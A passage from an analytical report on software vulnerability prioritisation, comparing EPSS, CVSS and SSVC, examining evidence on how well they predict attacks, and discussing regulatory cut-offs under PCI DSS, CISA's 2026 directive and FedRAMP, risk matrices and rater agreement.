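1. Four organisations run intrusion detectors and decoy computers that record attempted attacks. By the end of 2022 they had supplied 6.4 million records, each showing that someone tried to exploit a certain flaw on a certain day. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw.
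2. For every flaw, the developers collect 1,477 facts, such as the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, recent mentions on Twitter, and whether attack code is public. The list includes the NVD's answers to the CVSS questions.
3. A program uses a year of records to build a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
4. The trees turn today's facts about a flaw into a probability. If someone publishes attack code tomorrow, the probability can rise.

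The first version of EPSS was much simpler, using 16 facts about each flaw and fitting in a spreadsheet. It predicted attacks in the year after a flaw was published. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reports that this version could still match the coverage of a CVSS cut-off of 9 by flagging 181 flaws instead of 813. Version 2 moved to daily scores and a 30-day forecast because teams usually plan their repairs about a month ahead.

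Jacobs and colleagues tested version 3 by calculating scores for 1 December 2022 and comparing them with attacks over the next 30 days. The last column of this table divides coverage by effort, so a value of 1 is no better than choosing vulnerabilities at random.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Compared with luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs no account | 70% | 88.1% | 1.3 |
| CVSS 7.0 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | 1.4 |
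| CVSS 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 2.2 |
| Attacker can run code | 17% | 48% | 2.8 |
| EPSS, same effort as CVSS 9.1 | about 15% | 90.4% | 6.0 |
| EPSS 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | 11 |
| EPSS 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 19 |

A company could match the coverage of the CVSS 7.0 rule by fixing just under 14,000 flaws instead of 110,000. In the fourth row, the rule of fixing every flaw that lets an attacker run code worked better than a high CVSS cut-off, even though the rule uses a single fact about each flaw and the CVSS formula combines eight answers.

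The researchers also compared the rankings across all possible cut-offs by plotting efficiency against coverage and measuring the area under the curve. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking, it equals the share of flaws that attackers exploit, which was about 0.04 that month. CVSS had an area of 0.051 and EPSS version 3 had 0.78.

An EPSS score is a probability, so it should also match how often attacks occur. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a score of 0.1, attackers should try about 100 of them. Jacobs and colleagues found that the forecasts came close to this. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.0162, which they call objectively very low. But attacks are so rare that forecasting 4 percent for every flaw would have given an error of about 0.04. EPSS cut that error by more than half, which is good but less impressive than 0.0162 looks on its own.

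The bigger weakness is that the test was fairly easy. Sensors detected attacks on almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, out of 12,243 detected over the six and a half years ending that month. Attackers had almost certainly been using most of those 8,000 flaws already, and the model was trained on records up to the end of October. The test therefore mainly shows that EPSS can identify flaws already under attack, but teams also need to know which new flaws attackers will use next. The developers also tested their own model, using the same sensors that had supplied the training data.

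FIRST has since replaced this model, releasing version 4 in March 2025 and version 5 on 15 June 2026, according to *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026).

### Testing EPSS on newly listed attacks

Outsiders can use the KEV catalog to test both systems on newer threats, because CISA records when it adds each exploited vulnerability. For all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in the catalog, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, looked up the EPSS scores from the start of each month before CISA listed them. Only 244, or 19.9 percent, had reached 0.5, and another 275 had no earlier score. The researchers concluded that EPSS underperforms as a predictor of attacks.

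The 19.9 percent is EPSS's coverage at a cut-off of 0.5, which is an odd choice. A good forecaster will give most flaws low probabilities, and many of the exploited flaws will still come from that large group. Suppose EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 60 percent chance and 100,000 flaws a 1 percent chance, and is right about both. Attackers will exploit 600 flaws from the small group and 1,000 from the large one. A cut-off of 0.5 would miss those 1,000, most of the exploited flaws, even though the forecasts were perfect. Jacobs and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.36 and 0.088 for version 3. Their best cut-offs for the first two versions, which supplied the earlier scores in the KEV test, were 0.2 and 0.16.

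If a flaw appeared in the NVD and the KEV catalog in the same month, a monthly check would find no earlier EPSS score. Of the 951 flaws that had an earlier score, 26 percent reached 0.5. The other 275 still count against EPSS in practice, because a team can't act on a score that doesn't exist yet.

Koscinski and colleagues also report that CVSS gave high scores to exploited flaws more consistently than EPSS did. Among 600 flaws in Microsoft products, 13 were exploited. CVSS scored 12 of those above 7, while EPSS scored nine below 0.1 and had no score for three. But CVSS also scored more than half of all 600 flaws above 7. A team using that threshold would have had to fix more than 300 flaws to catch the 12, so less than 4 percent of its fixes would have been for exploited flaws.

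Martinuz and Ceravolo's comparison is fairer because it selects the same number of flaws with each system. They took flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, and listed the top 5 percent by CVSS and the top 5 percent by EPSS. They then counted how many flaws on each list CISA added to the KEV catalog in the following 180 days. They did the same for flaws published in the first quarter of 2026. All the EPSS scores came from version 4.

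| | March–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| On the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| On the CVSS list | 5 (could be 3 to 9) | 4 (could be 1 to 5) |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |
| Expected from random choice | 2 | about 0.6 |

The results for CVSS are ranges because many flaws have the same score. In 2025, 3,743 flaws scored 9.8, and only 1,678 places on the list were left for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the flaws published earliest, but CVSS does not rank one 9.8 above another. No choice among the tied flaws would have caught more than 9 of the 40 exploited flaws, so EPSS clearly did better that year. In early 2026, which system did better depends on how the ties are broken, and 11 exploited flaws are too few to support a conclusion.

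EPSS caught 40 percent of the later KEV entries in 2025. That is eight times what random selection would catch, but far less than the coverage its developers reported, partly because Martinuz and Ceravolo made the task harder by leaving out every flaw that was already in the catalog when they compared the scores. The 2025 group had 92 of these, more than twice as many as CISA added later. A team that waited 30 days for better information would have been too late for most of the flaws in that group that reached the catalog.

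CVSS and EPSS scores for the same flaw can move in opposite directions. A week after CVE-2025-68613 was published on 19 December 2025, it ranked in the top 5 percent on both, with a CVSS score of 9.9 from an organisation other than the NVD and an EPSS score of 0.035. By day 30, the NVD had given it 8.8, which took it out of the top 5 percent for CVSS, while its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on 11 March 2026.

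The results also depend on who supplied the CVSS scores. Organisations other than the NVD supplied most of the scores in the comparison. When Martinuz and Ceravolo discarded those scores, the CVSS list included one exploited flaw in 2025 and none in 2026. Flaws without a score dropped to the bottom of the ranking, so this does not necessarily mean that the NVD's analysts judged badly. But a team that relied only on the NVD's scores would have done no better than one that picked flaws at random.

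### Do different scoring systems agree?

In their study of 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS and EPSS with two other systems. One was SSVC, a decision tree that recommends an action instead of giving a score. The other was the Exploitability Index, a research model that uses a neural network to analyze a flaw's description and also factors in how often attackers have exploited the same product. It is sometimes confused with Microsoft's own rating of the same name.

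Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. Cohen's kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems, so any two agreed about as often as they would by chance.

CVSS and EPSS disagree a good deal, but less completely than the kappas suggest. To calculate kappa, the researchers divided each scale into ten equal parts and checked whether a flaw fell into the same part of both. If a flaw had a CVSS score of 9.5, its EPSS score had to be at least 0.9 to count as agreement. Very few flaws have a 90 percent chance of attack in a month, so the two systems would seem to disagree even if they ranked all the flaws in the same order. Correlations between rankings avoid this problem, and they showed a weak to moderate relationship.

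Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, made a similar comparison for industrial equipment. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to up to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for about three hours. The researchers reconstructed a simplified version of the network from public reports, making assumptions about the parts that investigators had not disclosed, and collected 592 flaws in 27 software products. They then compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a proprietary system from the defence company Lockheed Martin. (Their summary of earlier research wrongly describes the Exploitability Index in the 600-flaw study as Microsoft's.)

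For the 113 flaws with scores in both versions 2 and 3 of CVSS, the rankings from EPSS and IronMiner were strongly correlated, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means the same order. Each was moderately correlated with CVSS. SSVC had little relation to any of them, but its results varied too little for a strong correlation to be likely: 621 of the 659 entries in the full dataset got the same recommendation, to fix the flaw on the normal schedule. Even the two versions of CVSS differed by 1.5 points on average for the same flaw, and by as much as 5.7.

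EPSS and IronMiner probably agree partly because both draw on evidence such as public attack code and reports of attacks. Their agreement doesn't show that either is right. The paper reports that IronMiner correctly identifies 87.3 percent of the dangerous flaws in the KEV catalog. This is not an independent test, because Lockheed Martin built IronMiner's formula to predict which flaws are in that catalog. Three of the paper's six authors work for the company. Hellsten and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing scores in the abstract instead of asking how they would affect a particular network's defence. But their own results are also correlations, and they don't check any of the four systems against the flaws attackers later exploited.

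They suggest combining the scores, for instance in a weighted average, but acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgment and that nobody has yet validated the result. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging because the systems measure different things and a blend may only add noise. They would rather companies interpret each score according to which machines matter most to them. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, view EPSS more favourably and cite evidence that it outperforms CVSS, but warn that it misses some attacks and raises some false alarms.

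### What attack records leave out

All these tests of prediction rely on incomplete records of attacks. Most network sensors detect only attacks for which someone has written a recognition rule. Jacobs and colleagues say that their sensors are better at detecting attacks that arrive over a network than those that start on the victim's machine, and are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. Symantec's data, which Allodi and Massacci used, leave out attacks by motivated individuals on particular companies. A flaw that spies use against only a few targets could easily count as unexploited in either dataset.

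CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks, and a clear remedy such as a patch. Hellsten and colleagues note that such requirements can keep dangerous flaws out, and that the catalog concentrates on systems the US government uses. In December 2022 it contained 866 flaws and covered only 5.9 percent of the flaws that EPSS sensors recorded attackers trying to exploit. Almost half of its entries had no recorded attack that month. EPSS and the KEV catalog therefore count different things, and a model that predicts failed attempts by automated scanners well might do badly at predicting what CISA will list.

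CISA's dates are also a problem because they show when the agency listed a flaw, which may be long after the attacks began. Some of the "early warnings" in a test based on KEV may therefore have come after attackers had started exploiting the flaw.

NIST has proposed a way to estimate how many exploited flaws the lists miss. In 2025, Mell and Spring introduced a metric called LEV, for "likely exploited vulnerabilities", which combines a flaw's past EPSS scores into a probability that attackers have already used it. If a flaw scored 0.05 in each of twelve 30-day periods, the probability of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 percent. But this calculation assumes that the periods are independent. If attackers either adopt a flaw early or never use it, the true probability could be much closer to 5 percent than to 46. LEV also inherits any errors in EPSS, including those caused by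 attacks that EPSS's sensors miss.

Companies often fix high-scoring flaws first, which can also hide a real link between CVSS scores and attacks. Suppose attackers would exploit 20 of 100 Critical flaws and 10 of 100 Medium ones if nobody fixed any. Companies rush to fix the Critical flaws, and attackers lose interest in half of the 20 because few targets are left. The records then show 10 exploited flaws in each group, so the score appears worthless even though the Critical flaws were more attractive to attackers. This effect should be weaker in the EPSS data, which include attempts on machines that don't have the flaw, but attackers may stop trying if they expect to fail.

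The bias can also work in the opposite direction. If security companies write detection rules for Critical flaws first, their sensors will detect more of the attacks on those flaws. None of the studies measures the size of either effect, so we can't safely conclude from them that attackers ignore severity.

### Is it fair to expect CVSS to predict attacks?

FIRST can reply that a CVSS base score is meant to measure severity, which is only one part of risk, and that all this research tests it on something else. An insurer likewise needs the value of a house and its chance of flooding as separate figures. If the valuation already included the chance of a flood, multiplying the two would count that chance twice. On this view, the weak correlation between CVSS and EPSS is a good sign, because a team with both scores knows more than a team with only one. FIRST can also point out that it publishes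 both, so it does not ignore the chance of attack.

This is a good defence of CVSS as a measure, but a weaker defence of how people use the scores. US government guidance quoted by Allodi and Massacci told organisations to use base scores to help decide which flaws to fix first, and more than half of the CVSS users in Wunder and colleagues' survey said they did so. Ranking flaws by severity alone makes sense only if they are all about equally likely to be attacked, or if the severe ones are likelier targets, and the evidence gives little support to either assumption. Even specialists mix up severity and the likelihood of attack. Koscinski and colleagues warn readers not to confuse them, yet also argue that all 13 exploited Microsoft flaws should have had CVSS scores above 9 because attackers were exploiting them.

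The comparison with insurance is also imperfect because a CVSS score isn't an amount of harm. An insurer can multiply a house's value in money by a probability to get an expected loss. But a flaw that scores 9.8 isn't twice as harmful as one that scores 4.9, so multiplying a CVSS score by an EPSS score doesn't produce a measure of risk, although one of the formulas that Hellsten and colleagues propose uses something close to this multiplication. A team with both scores still has to decide whether a flaw that scores 9.8 and has a 2 percent chance of attack should come before one that scores 6.5 and has a 40 percent chance.

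Part of the base score is also harder to defend as a measure of severity alone. Up to 3.9 of the 9.8 points depend on how easy the attack is, such as whether it works over a network or needs an account. All else being equal, attackers should prefer easy attacks, so at least this part of the score should be related to what they do. Bozorgi and colleagues' early result suggests that the relation is weak, though they compared this part with published attack code, not with actual attacks. Criminals may care more about how many people use a product and how much money they can make from those users, and CVSS considers neither.

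If CVSS measures severity, the right test is whether attacks on high-scoring flaws do more damage than attacks on low-scoring ones. None of these studies runs this test, because their records show only whether attackers used a flaw, not what the victims lost. Koscinski and colleagues call for data on how exploited flaws affected organisations. With such data, a researcher could take a few hundred exploited flaws and check whether those rated Critical did more damage than those rated Medium.

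## What happens when a score decides what must be done?

Many rules and contracts require action based on a rating without any evidence that the rating predicts damage. They use a *cut-off*, the score at which a different action is required. A cut-off is easy to enforce, but it can mean that a small difference between two ratings greatly changes what a company has to do.

### The payment-card limit

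Companies that handle card payments must follow a security standard called PCI DSS, usually because their contracts with banks and card networks require it. An approved outside firm must scan their internet-facing systems at least every three months. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, a vulnerability generally fails if its CVSS score is 4.0 or higher, and some problems, such as default passwords, fail automatically. One failure is enough to fail the whole scan, according to Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*.

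A server with a flaw scored at either 4.8 or 7.4, MyPallete's two scores, would fail. But if a scanning firm had relied on CISA's score for the curl flaw disputed in December 2024, a system with that flaw would have failed in the afternoon, when the score was 9.1, and passed in the evening, when it was 3.4. The system would also have failed at 5.3, the score that Stenberg proposed.

The rule therefore has to specify whose score counts. According to Praetorian, the scanning firm uses the NVD's version 3.1 score if there is one, then version 3.0, then version 2.0, and calculates its own only if all three are missing. This fixed order stops a company from picking the most convenient score. But the NVD no longer scores every flaw, so scanning firms may have to rate more flaws themselves, and two firms could reach different verdicts on the same system.

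Scans of a company's internal systems have no such limit. According to Tevora's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Vulnerability Scanning*, companies may use their own scoring method there if they can show how they evaluate flaws and why they decided to fix some and not others.

### Errors near the line

Suppose a company has a week to fix any flaw that scores 7.0 or more. One flaw has a true score of 7.2, meaning the average that a very large number of competent raters would give it. Raters' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8, a value invented for this example. The cut-off is 0.2 points, or 0.25 standard deviations, below the true score. About 40 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 0.25 standard deviations below its mean, so about 40 percent of raters would score the flaw below 7.0 and let it wait.

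Two independent raters would land on opposite sides of the line 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses differ. The same error matters much less for flaws further from the line:

| True score | Raters who put it below 7.0 | Pairs of raters who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 40% | 48% |
| 7.6 | 23% | 35% |
| 8.2 | 7% | 12% |
| 9.0 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Adding raters makes the score more reliable, but only slowly. If four people scored the 7.2 flaw independently and the company used their average, the standard deviation of that average would be 0.4, half that of a single score, and the chance of a result below 7.0 would fall from 40 to 31 percent. With 16 raters, the chance would still be 16 percent. It is also doubtful that averaging CVSS scores makes sense.

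Real errors don't follow a smooth normal curve, because one changed answer can move a CVSS score by a full point. The formula also adds error, since FIRST allows a vector's score to be up to 0.5 points outside the band its experts chose. Any cut-off has this problem, whether it is 7.0 or the 6.5 in Shostack's DREAD example, and moving it only changes which flaws are close to it.

### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

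CISA can order US civilian agencies to fix flaws by a deadline. Its 2019 directive on internet-facing systems allowed 15 days for Critical flaws and 30 for High ones, so a score of 9.0 instead of 8.9 halved the time allowed. A 2021 directive instead set deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalog of exploited flaws. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which combines the two approaches. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that the new directive revokes both earlier ones.

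The new directive doesn't use a CVSS score. An agency needs the answers to four questions:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software (or disclose everything on the system), or only partial control?

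CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives a deadline for each of the 16 combinations. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken into the system.

| | Not automatable, partial | Not automatable, total | Automatable, partial | Automatable, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not in KEV, not exposed** | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
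| **Not in KEV, exposed** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **In KEV, not exposed** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| **In KEV, exposed** | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |

Small differences in judgment can still have large effects. Of the 32 pairs of combinations that differ in only one answer, 25 give the agency different obligations. For example, an automatable flaw that gives total control but isn't in the KEV catalog can wait 60 days on an internal system but only 3 days on a public one.

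People should find these questions easier to agree on than most CVSS questions. Anyone can look up whether a flaw is in the KEV catalog, and according to Tenable, a security company, CISA also publishes answers on automation and control for every listed vulnerability. Agencies have to judge only whether their own systems are exposed, so they have little to disagree about, but if CISA makes a mistake, they will all repeat it. People can also disagree about whether control is partial or total, because "partial" includes attacks with a sufficiently low chance of gaining total control.

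In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein warns that information about automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify. It adds that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them or that have no patch. The firm calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will treat them as a schedule for every organisation. The directive binds contractors only through their contracts, but it requires agencies to review those contracts.

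Federal patching deadlines used to average two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA's Chris Butera said that at one agency he didn't name, 1 percent of flaws would need fixing within three days and more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog, welcomed the clearer criteria but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. Agencies must start following the new timelines by 7 December 2026, so it's too early to know who is right.

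### Cloud services that rate their own flaws

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, is also moving away from CVSS. Under the old system, every flaw a scanner found started with a deadline based on its CVSS score, according to Endor Labs' *FedRAMP 2026 Vulnerability Rules Make Reachability a Requirement*. FedRAMP (2026) originally planned to make its new rules mandatory in June 2027, but brought the date forward to 7 December 2026 because of CISA's directive. It says it will revoke the certification of any service that still isn't following them after 7 March 2027. As of mid-November 2026, FedRAMP had posted no public notice of a postponement.

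Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the cloud provider estimates how badly an attack would affect government customers, from N1 for minimal effects to N5 for debilitating effects on more than one agency. It also decides whether attackers are likely to be able to exploit the flaw and whether they can reach it from the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) turns these judgments into time limits. These are the limits for Class C, the second strictest of four classes:

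| Rating | Likely exploitable, reachable | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The provider should remove the flaw or at least reduce its rating within that time. If an attack could affect one agency, the flaw is rated N3 if the effect would be "disruptive" and N4 if it would be "debilitating". For a reachable, likely exploitable flaw, choosing N4 cuts the limit from 16 days to 4, and the provider should also treat the flaw as a reportable incident until its rating falls to N3.

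### Can a risk matrix put risks in the wrong order?

FedRAMP's table is a *risk matrix*, a grid that sorts risks by likelihood and severity and gives each cell a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that many industries had adopted such grids although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He also showed mathematically that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

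One of his examples uses a matrix with only four cells. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and count as high from 0.5 upwards. A risk is High if both are high, Medium if one is, and Low if neither is. Its true size is likelihood times severity. Now suppose that severe events are rarer, so that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. Three such risks might be:

| Likelihood | Severity | True size | Matrix rating |
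|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.11 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

The Low risk is the largest. The same happens whenever likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, because their product is above 0.125 when both are below 0.5 and at most 0.125 otherwise. The matrix always puts such a Low and Medium risk in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would get the order right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, adds that a matrix can make ranking errors even when likelihood and severity are unrelated.

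*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) finds a similar reversal in a matrix from a US military standard. A one-ounce leak that happens five times an hour releases 52.5 pounds in a week, while a single larger leak releases 10 pounds. The matrix ranks the single leak higher because it rates each small leak as minor. However, this comparison assumes that only the total matters, and 10 pounds of a toxic liquid released at once could be worse than 52.5 pounds released over a week.

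Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10 percent. Very different risks can fall in the same cell. In FedRAMP's table, an N5 flaw that attackers are unlikely to exploit gets the same 16 days as a reachable N3 flaw they are likely to exploit. These two risks might be about equal, but the labels don't show how unlikely the first attack is or how much more damage it would do.

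Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, defends matrices as a quick way to get results from a workshop and present them. He accepts that they have many limitations and can produce misleading ratings when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In a reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example of how to define them. Better definitions would help raters agree, but they can't fix the four-cell matrix, because its boundaries are already precise.

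A better defence is that Cox proved such errors can happen but didn't show how often they do. Some matrices are also less prone to reversals. Suppose each step on the likelihood and loss scales covers values five times as large as the step before, and the priority is the sum of the two step numbers. If two risks' sums differ by at least two, the risk with the higher sum is always larger. This works only if the team can estimate likelihoods and losses well enough to place them on such scales.

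### Working backwards from the wanted result

People who know where the cut-off is can choose answers that put a flaw on the side they want. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' survey answered "physical" to get a web server's flaw rated Low. If the other answers match the NVD's, that change lowers the score from 5.3 to 2.4, enough to turn a failed payment-card scan into a pass. Unlike the participant, a company facing a failed scan would gain from the lower score.

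The incentive can also push ratings up. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, researchers gain from a high rating if payment depends on severity. Until January 2026, when it ended its bounties, the curl project paid this way, so its team and the people who reported flaws had opposite interests in the rating.

Cloud providers under FedRAMP have a clear reason to rate low. A Class C provider that decides a reachable N4 flaw isn't likely exploitable gets 64 days instead of 4. FedRAMP recommends no method for deciding this, because exploitability depends on so many factors. It also notes that most flaws found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable. A dishonest "not likely exploitable" is therefore harder to spot, because that rating is often correct.

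FedRAMP seems to expect some abuse. It warns that providers who carelessly label a flaw "not likely exploitable" are more likely to suffer an attack, and that reckless or deliberate misuse of the label will count against their certification. Providers must report a flaw's past ratings along with its current one, so an agency can notice a suspicious reduction. They must also explain why a flaw is overdue or why they have decided to accept it. But the required details don't include a reason for labeling a flaw not likely exploitable, which is odd given how much extra time the label can allow. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports critics' concern that providers will rush to satisfy the reporting rules without improving security.

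This evidence shows that people have reasons to adjust ratings, and the survey shows that some do so even without a reward, but neither shows how often vendors or auditors do. A researcher could compare vendors' scores with independent scores for the same flaws, and check whether the vendors' scores fall just below a cut-off more often. The vendors' scores alone wouldn't be enough, because the CVSS formula produces some values far more often than others.

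Rules can make manipulation harder. CISA itself answers three of the four questions in its directive, and FedRAMP requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary. Some rules also let people change the answer by reducing the danger. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency can change its deadline by taking a system off the internet. This removes attackers' easiest way in and, for an automatable flaw that gives total control but isn't in the KEV catalog, extends the deadline from 3 days to 60.

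### How likely must danger be before acting?

Organisations often have to act before they know how serious a danger is. In October 2026, CISA gave federal agencies until a Thursday to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. On Tuesday of that week, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. Whether it makes sense to act on such incomplete information depends on how bad each of two possible mistakes would be.

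Let C be the cost of acting when there was no danger, and L the cost of failing to act when there was. Let p be the probability of danger, and count the cost as zero when the decision turns out to be right. Then:

- the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C
- the expected cost of waiting is p × L

Acting is better when (1 − p) × C < p × L. Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + L), so the rule is to act when

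p > C / (C + L)

If a needless fix causes a loss of 1 and a missed danger causes a loss of 9, the threshold for acting is a 10 percent chance of danger. At exactly 10 percent, both choices have an expected loss of 0.9. A team can therefore be right to act on a danger that is probably not there, and AI developers who add safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability seem to reason similarly.

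A fix costs money even when the danger is real, so L should be the loss that the fix would prevent, minus the cost of the fix. The rule also treats each decision separately, so a team that can't afford every fix that passes the test still has to choose the ones that prevent the most loss for the money.

To use the rule, a team needs a probability and both costs in the same unit, such as money. An ordinal rating provides neither. "High" could mean a 2 percent or a 40 percent chance of an attack, and a CVSS score of 7.4 doesn't mean a 74 percent chance.

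A team can sometimes use past records to turn a label into a rough probability. In Allodi and Massacci's data, attackers had exploited 8.7 percent of the flaws that scored 9 or more. With C = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10 percent, so a team that knew nothing else about such a flaw would wait. If L, the loss from a missed danger, were 19 instead, the threshold would be 5 percent and the team would act. The rating is the same in both cases, so a cut-off based on the rating alone would be wrong for one of them.

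EPSS scores are probabilities, so any cut-off implies a ratio between the cost of a missed attack and the cost of a needless fix. Jacobs and colleagues' cut-off of 0.088 makes sense if that ratio is about ten to one, and their cut-off of 0.36 makes sense if it is a little under two to one. But EPSS estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw anywhere. A company needs the chance that an attack will succeed against its own systems, which is usually much lower.

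## What makes severity ratings more consistent?

A cut-off does less damage if raters seldom disagree. Microsoft's bug bar and CVSS version 4.0, which dropped the scope question, were designed to prevent disagreement by removing judgments that raters found hard. Other remedies are meant to improve raters' judgments or have a language model make them. The evidence for these other remedies varies a lot.

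### Facts in, an action out

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that recommends an action instead of giving a score. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as an alternative to CVSS. One reason, according to CERT/CC's *Current state of practice*, is that schemes that only add questions to CVSS will probably inherit the inconsistency of the existing questions. CISA developed its own tree with the Software Engineering Institute in 2020, according to its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

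CISA (2022) published a guide to that tree. The flaw in the banking app MyPallete, which IPA scored 4.8 and the NVD 7.4, would go through it roughly like this:

1. *Exploitation* can be none, public proof of concept, or active. Suppose nobody has reported an attack. The answer is still "public proof of concept", because the guide lists faulty certificate checks as a weakness with a well-known method of attack, for which ordinary web-proxy software is enough.
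2. *Automatable* is "yes" or "no", as in CISA's 2026 patching directive. One effective barrier makes it "no". Here the attacker first has to get between a customer's phone and the bank, so the answer is probably "no".
3. *Technical impact* is "total" or "partial", also as in the directive. IPA and the NVD disagreed about how much an attacker could read and alter, so they could disagree again here.
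4. *Mission and well-being* is low, medium or high. It combines how important the app is to the organisations that use it with how badly people could suffer.

The table shows the result for each remaining combination, before and after attacks begin.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attacks yet, partial impact** | Track | Track | Track* |
| **No attacks yet, total impact** | Track | Track* | Attend |
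| **Attacks under way, partial impact** | Track | Track | Attend |
| **Attacks under way, total impact** | Track | Attend | Act |

Track and Track* both mean fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, with closer monitoring for Track*. Attend means fixing it sooner, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible. Until attacks begin, the dispute between IPA and the NVD affects the timing only if the fourth answer is "high". Raters using the tree can therefore disagree on some answers without changing how soon the flaw is fixed. News of an attack can also change the tree's result, whereas it would leave a CVSS base score unchanged.

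The fourth answer, though, depends on the analyst's judgement. Under CISA's definitions, software is "essential" if it directly provides a function that an organisation exists to perform. It is "support" if it only helps with such functions at two or more organisations. A bank with few branches might call its app essential, while an analyst who sees the app as a convenience would choose "support". "Essential" always makes the combined answer high, whereas "support" makes it medium unless the harm to people is irreversible. In 11 of the 12 possible combinations of the first three answers, the fourth can change the recommended action. CISA also doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer to any of the questions, so analysts who lack information have to pick the most reasonable assumption, and they may not all pick the same one.

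### How well did SSVC's authors agree?

CERT/CC tested whether analysts using SSVC agreed with each other before it published the first full version. *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a pilot in which six analysts each assessed nine vulnerabilities twice, once as the supplier of the software and once as an organisation using it. Everyone worked from the same information sheet, so that differences in research skill wouldn't affect the result. The pilot measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters.

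| Question | Possible answers | Fleiss' kappa | Largest gap between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 3 | 0.81 | 1 step |
| Technical impact | 2 | 0.68 | 1 step |
| Exposure of the system | 3 | 0.48 | 1 step |
| Value of the supplier's portfolio | 2 | 0.26 | 1 step |
| Mission impact | 5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Safety impact | 5 | 0.12 | 2 steps |
| **Result for users of the software** | 4 | 0.30 | 2 steps |
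| **Result for suppliers** | 4 | 0.23 | 1 step |

The analysts agreed well on whether attackers were using a flaw but poorly on how much the flaw mattered to an organisation. They were all reading about the same imaginary organisation, so their different answers about mission can't be explained by differences in the systems being run, as they could be for two real hospitals. The lowest results are disappointing for a scheme whose purpose is to recommend an action. They may understate agreement on the action, because CERT/CC describes the measure as comparing whole paths through the tree, and two analysts can reach the same action by different paths.

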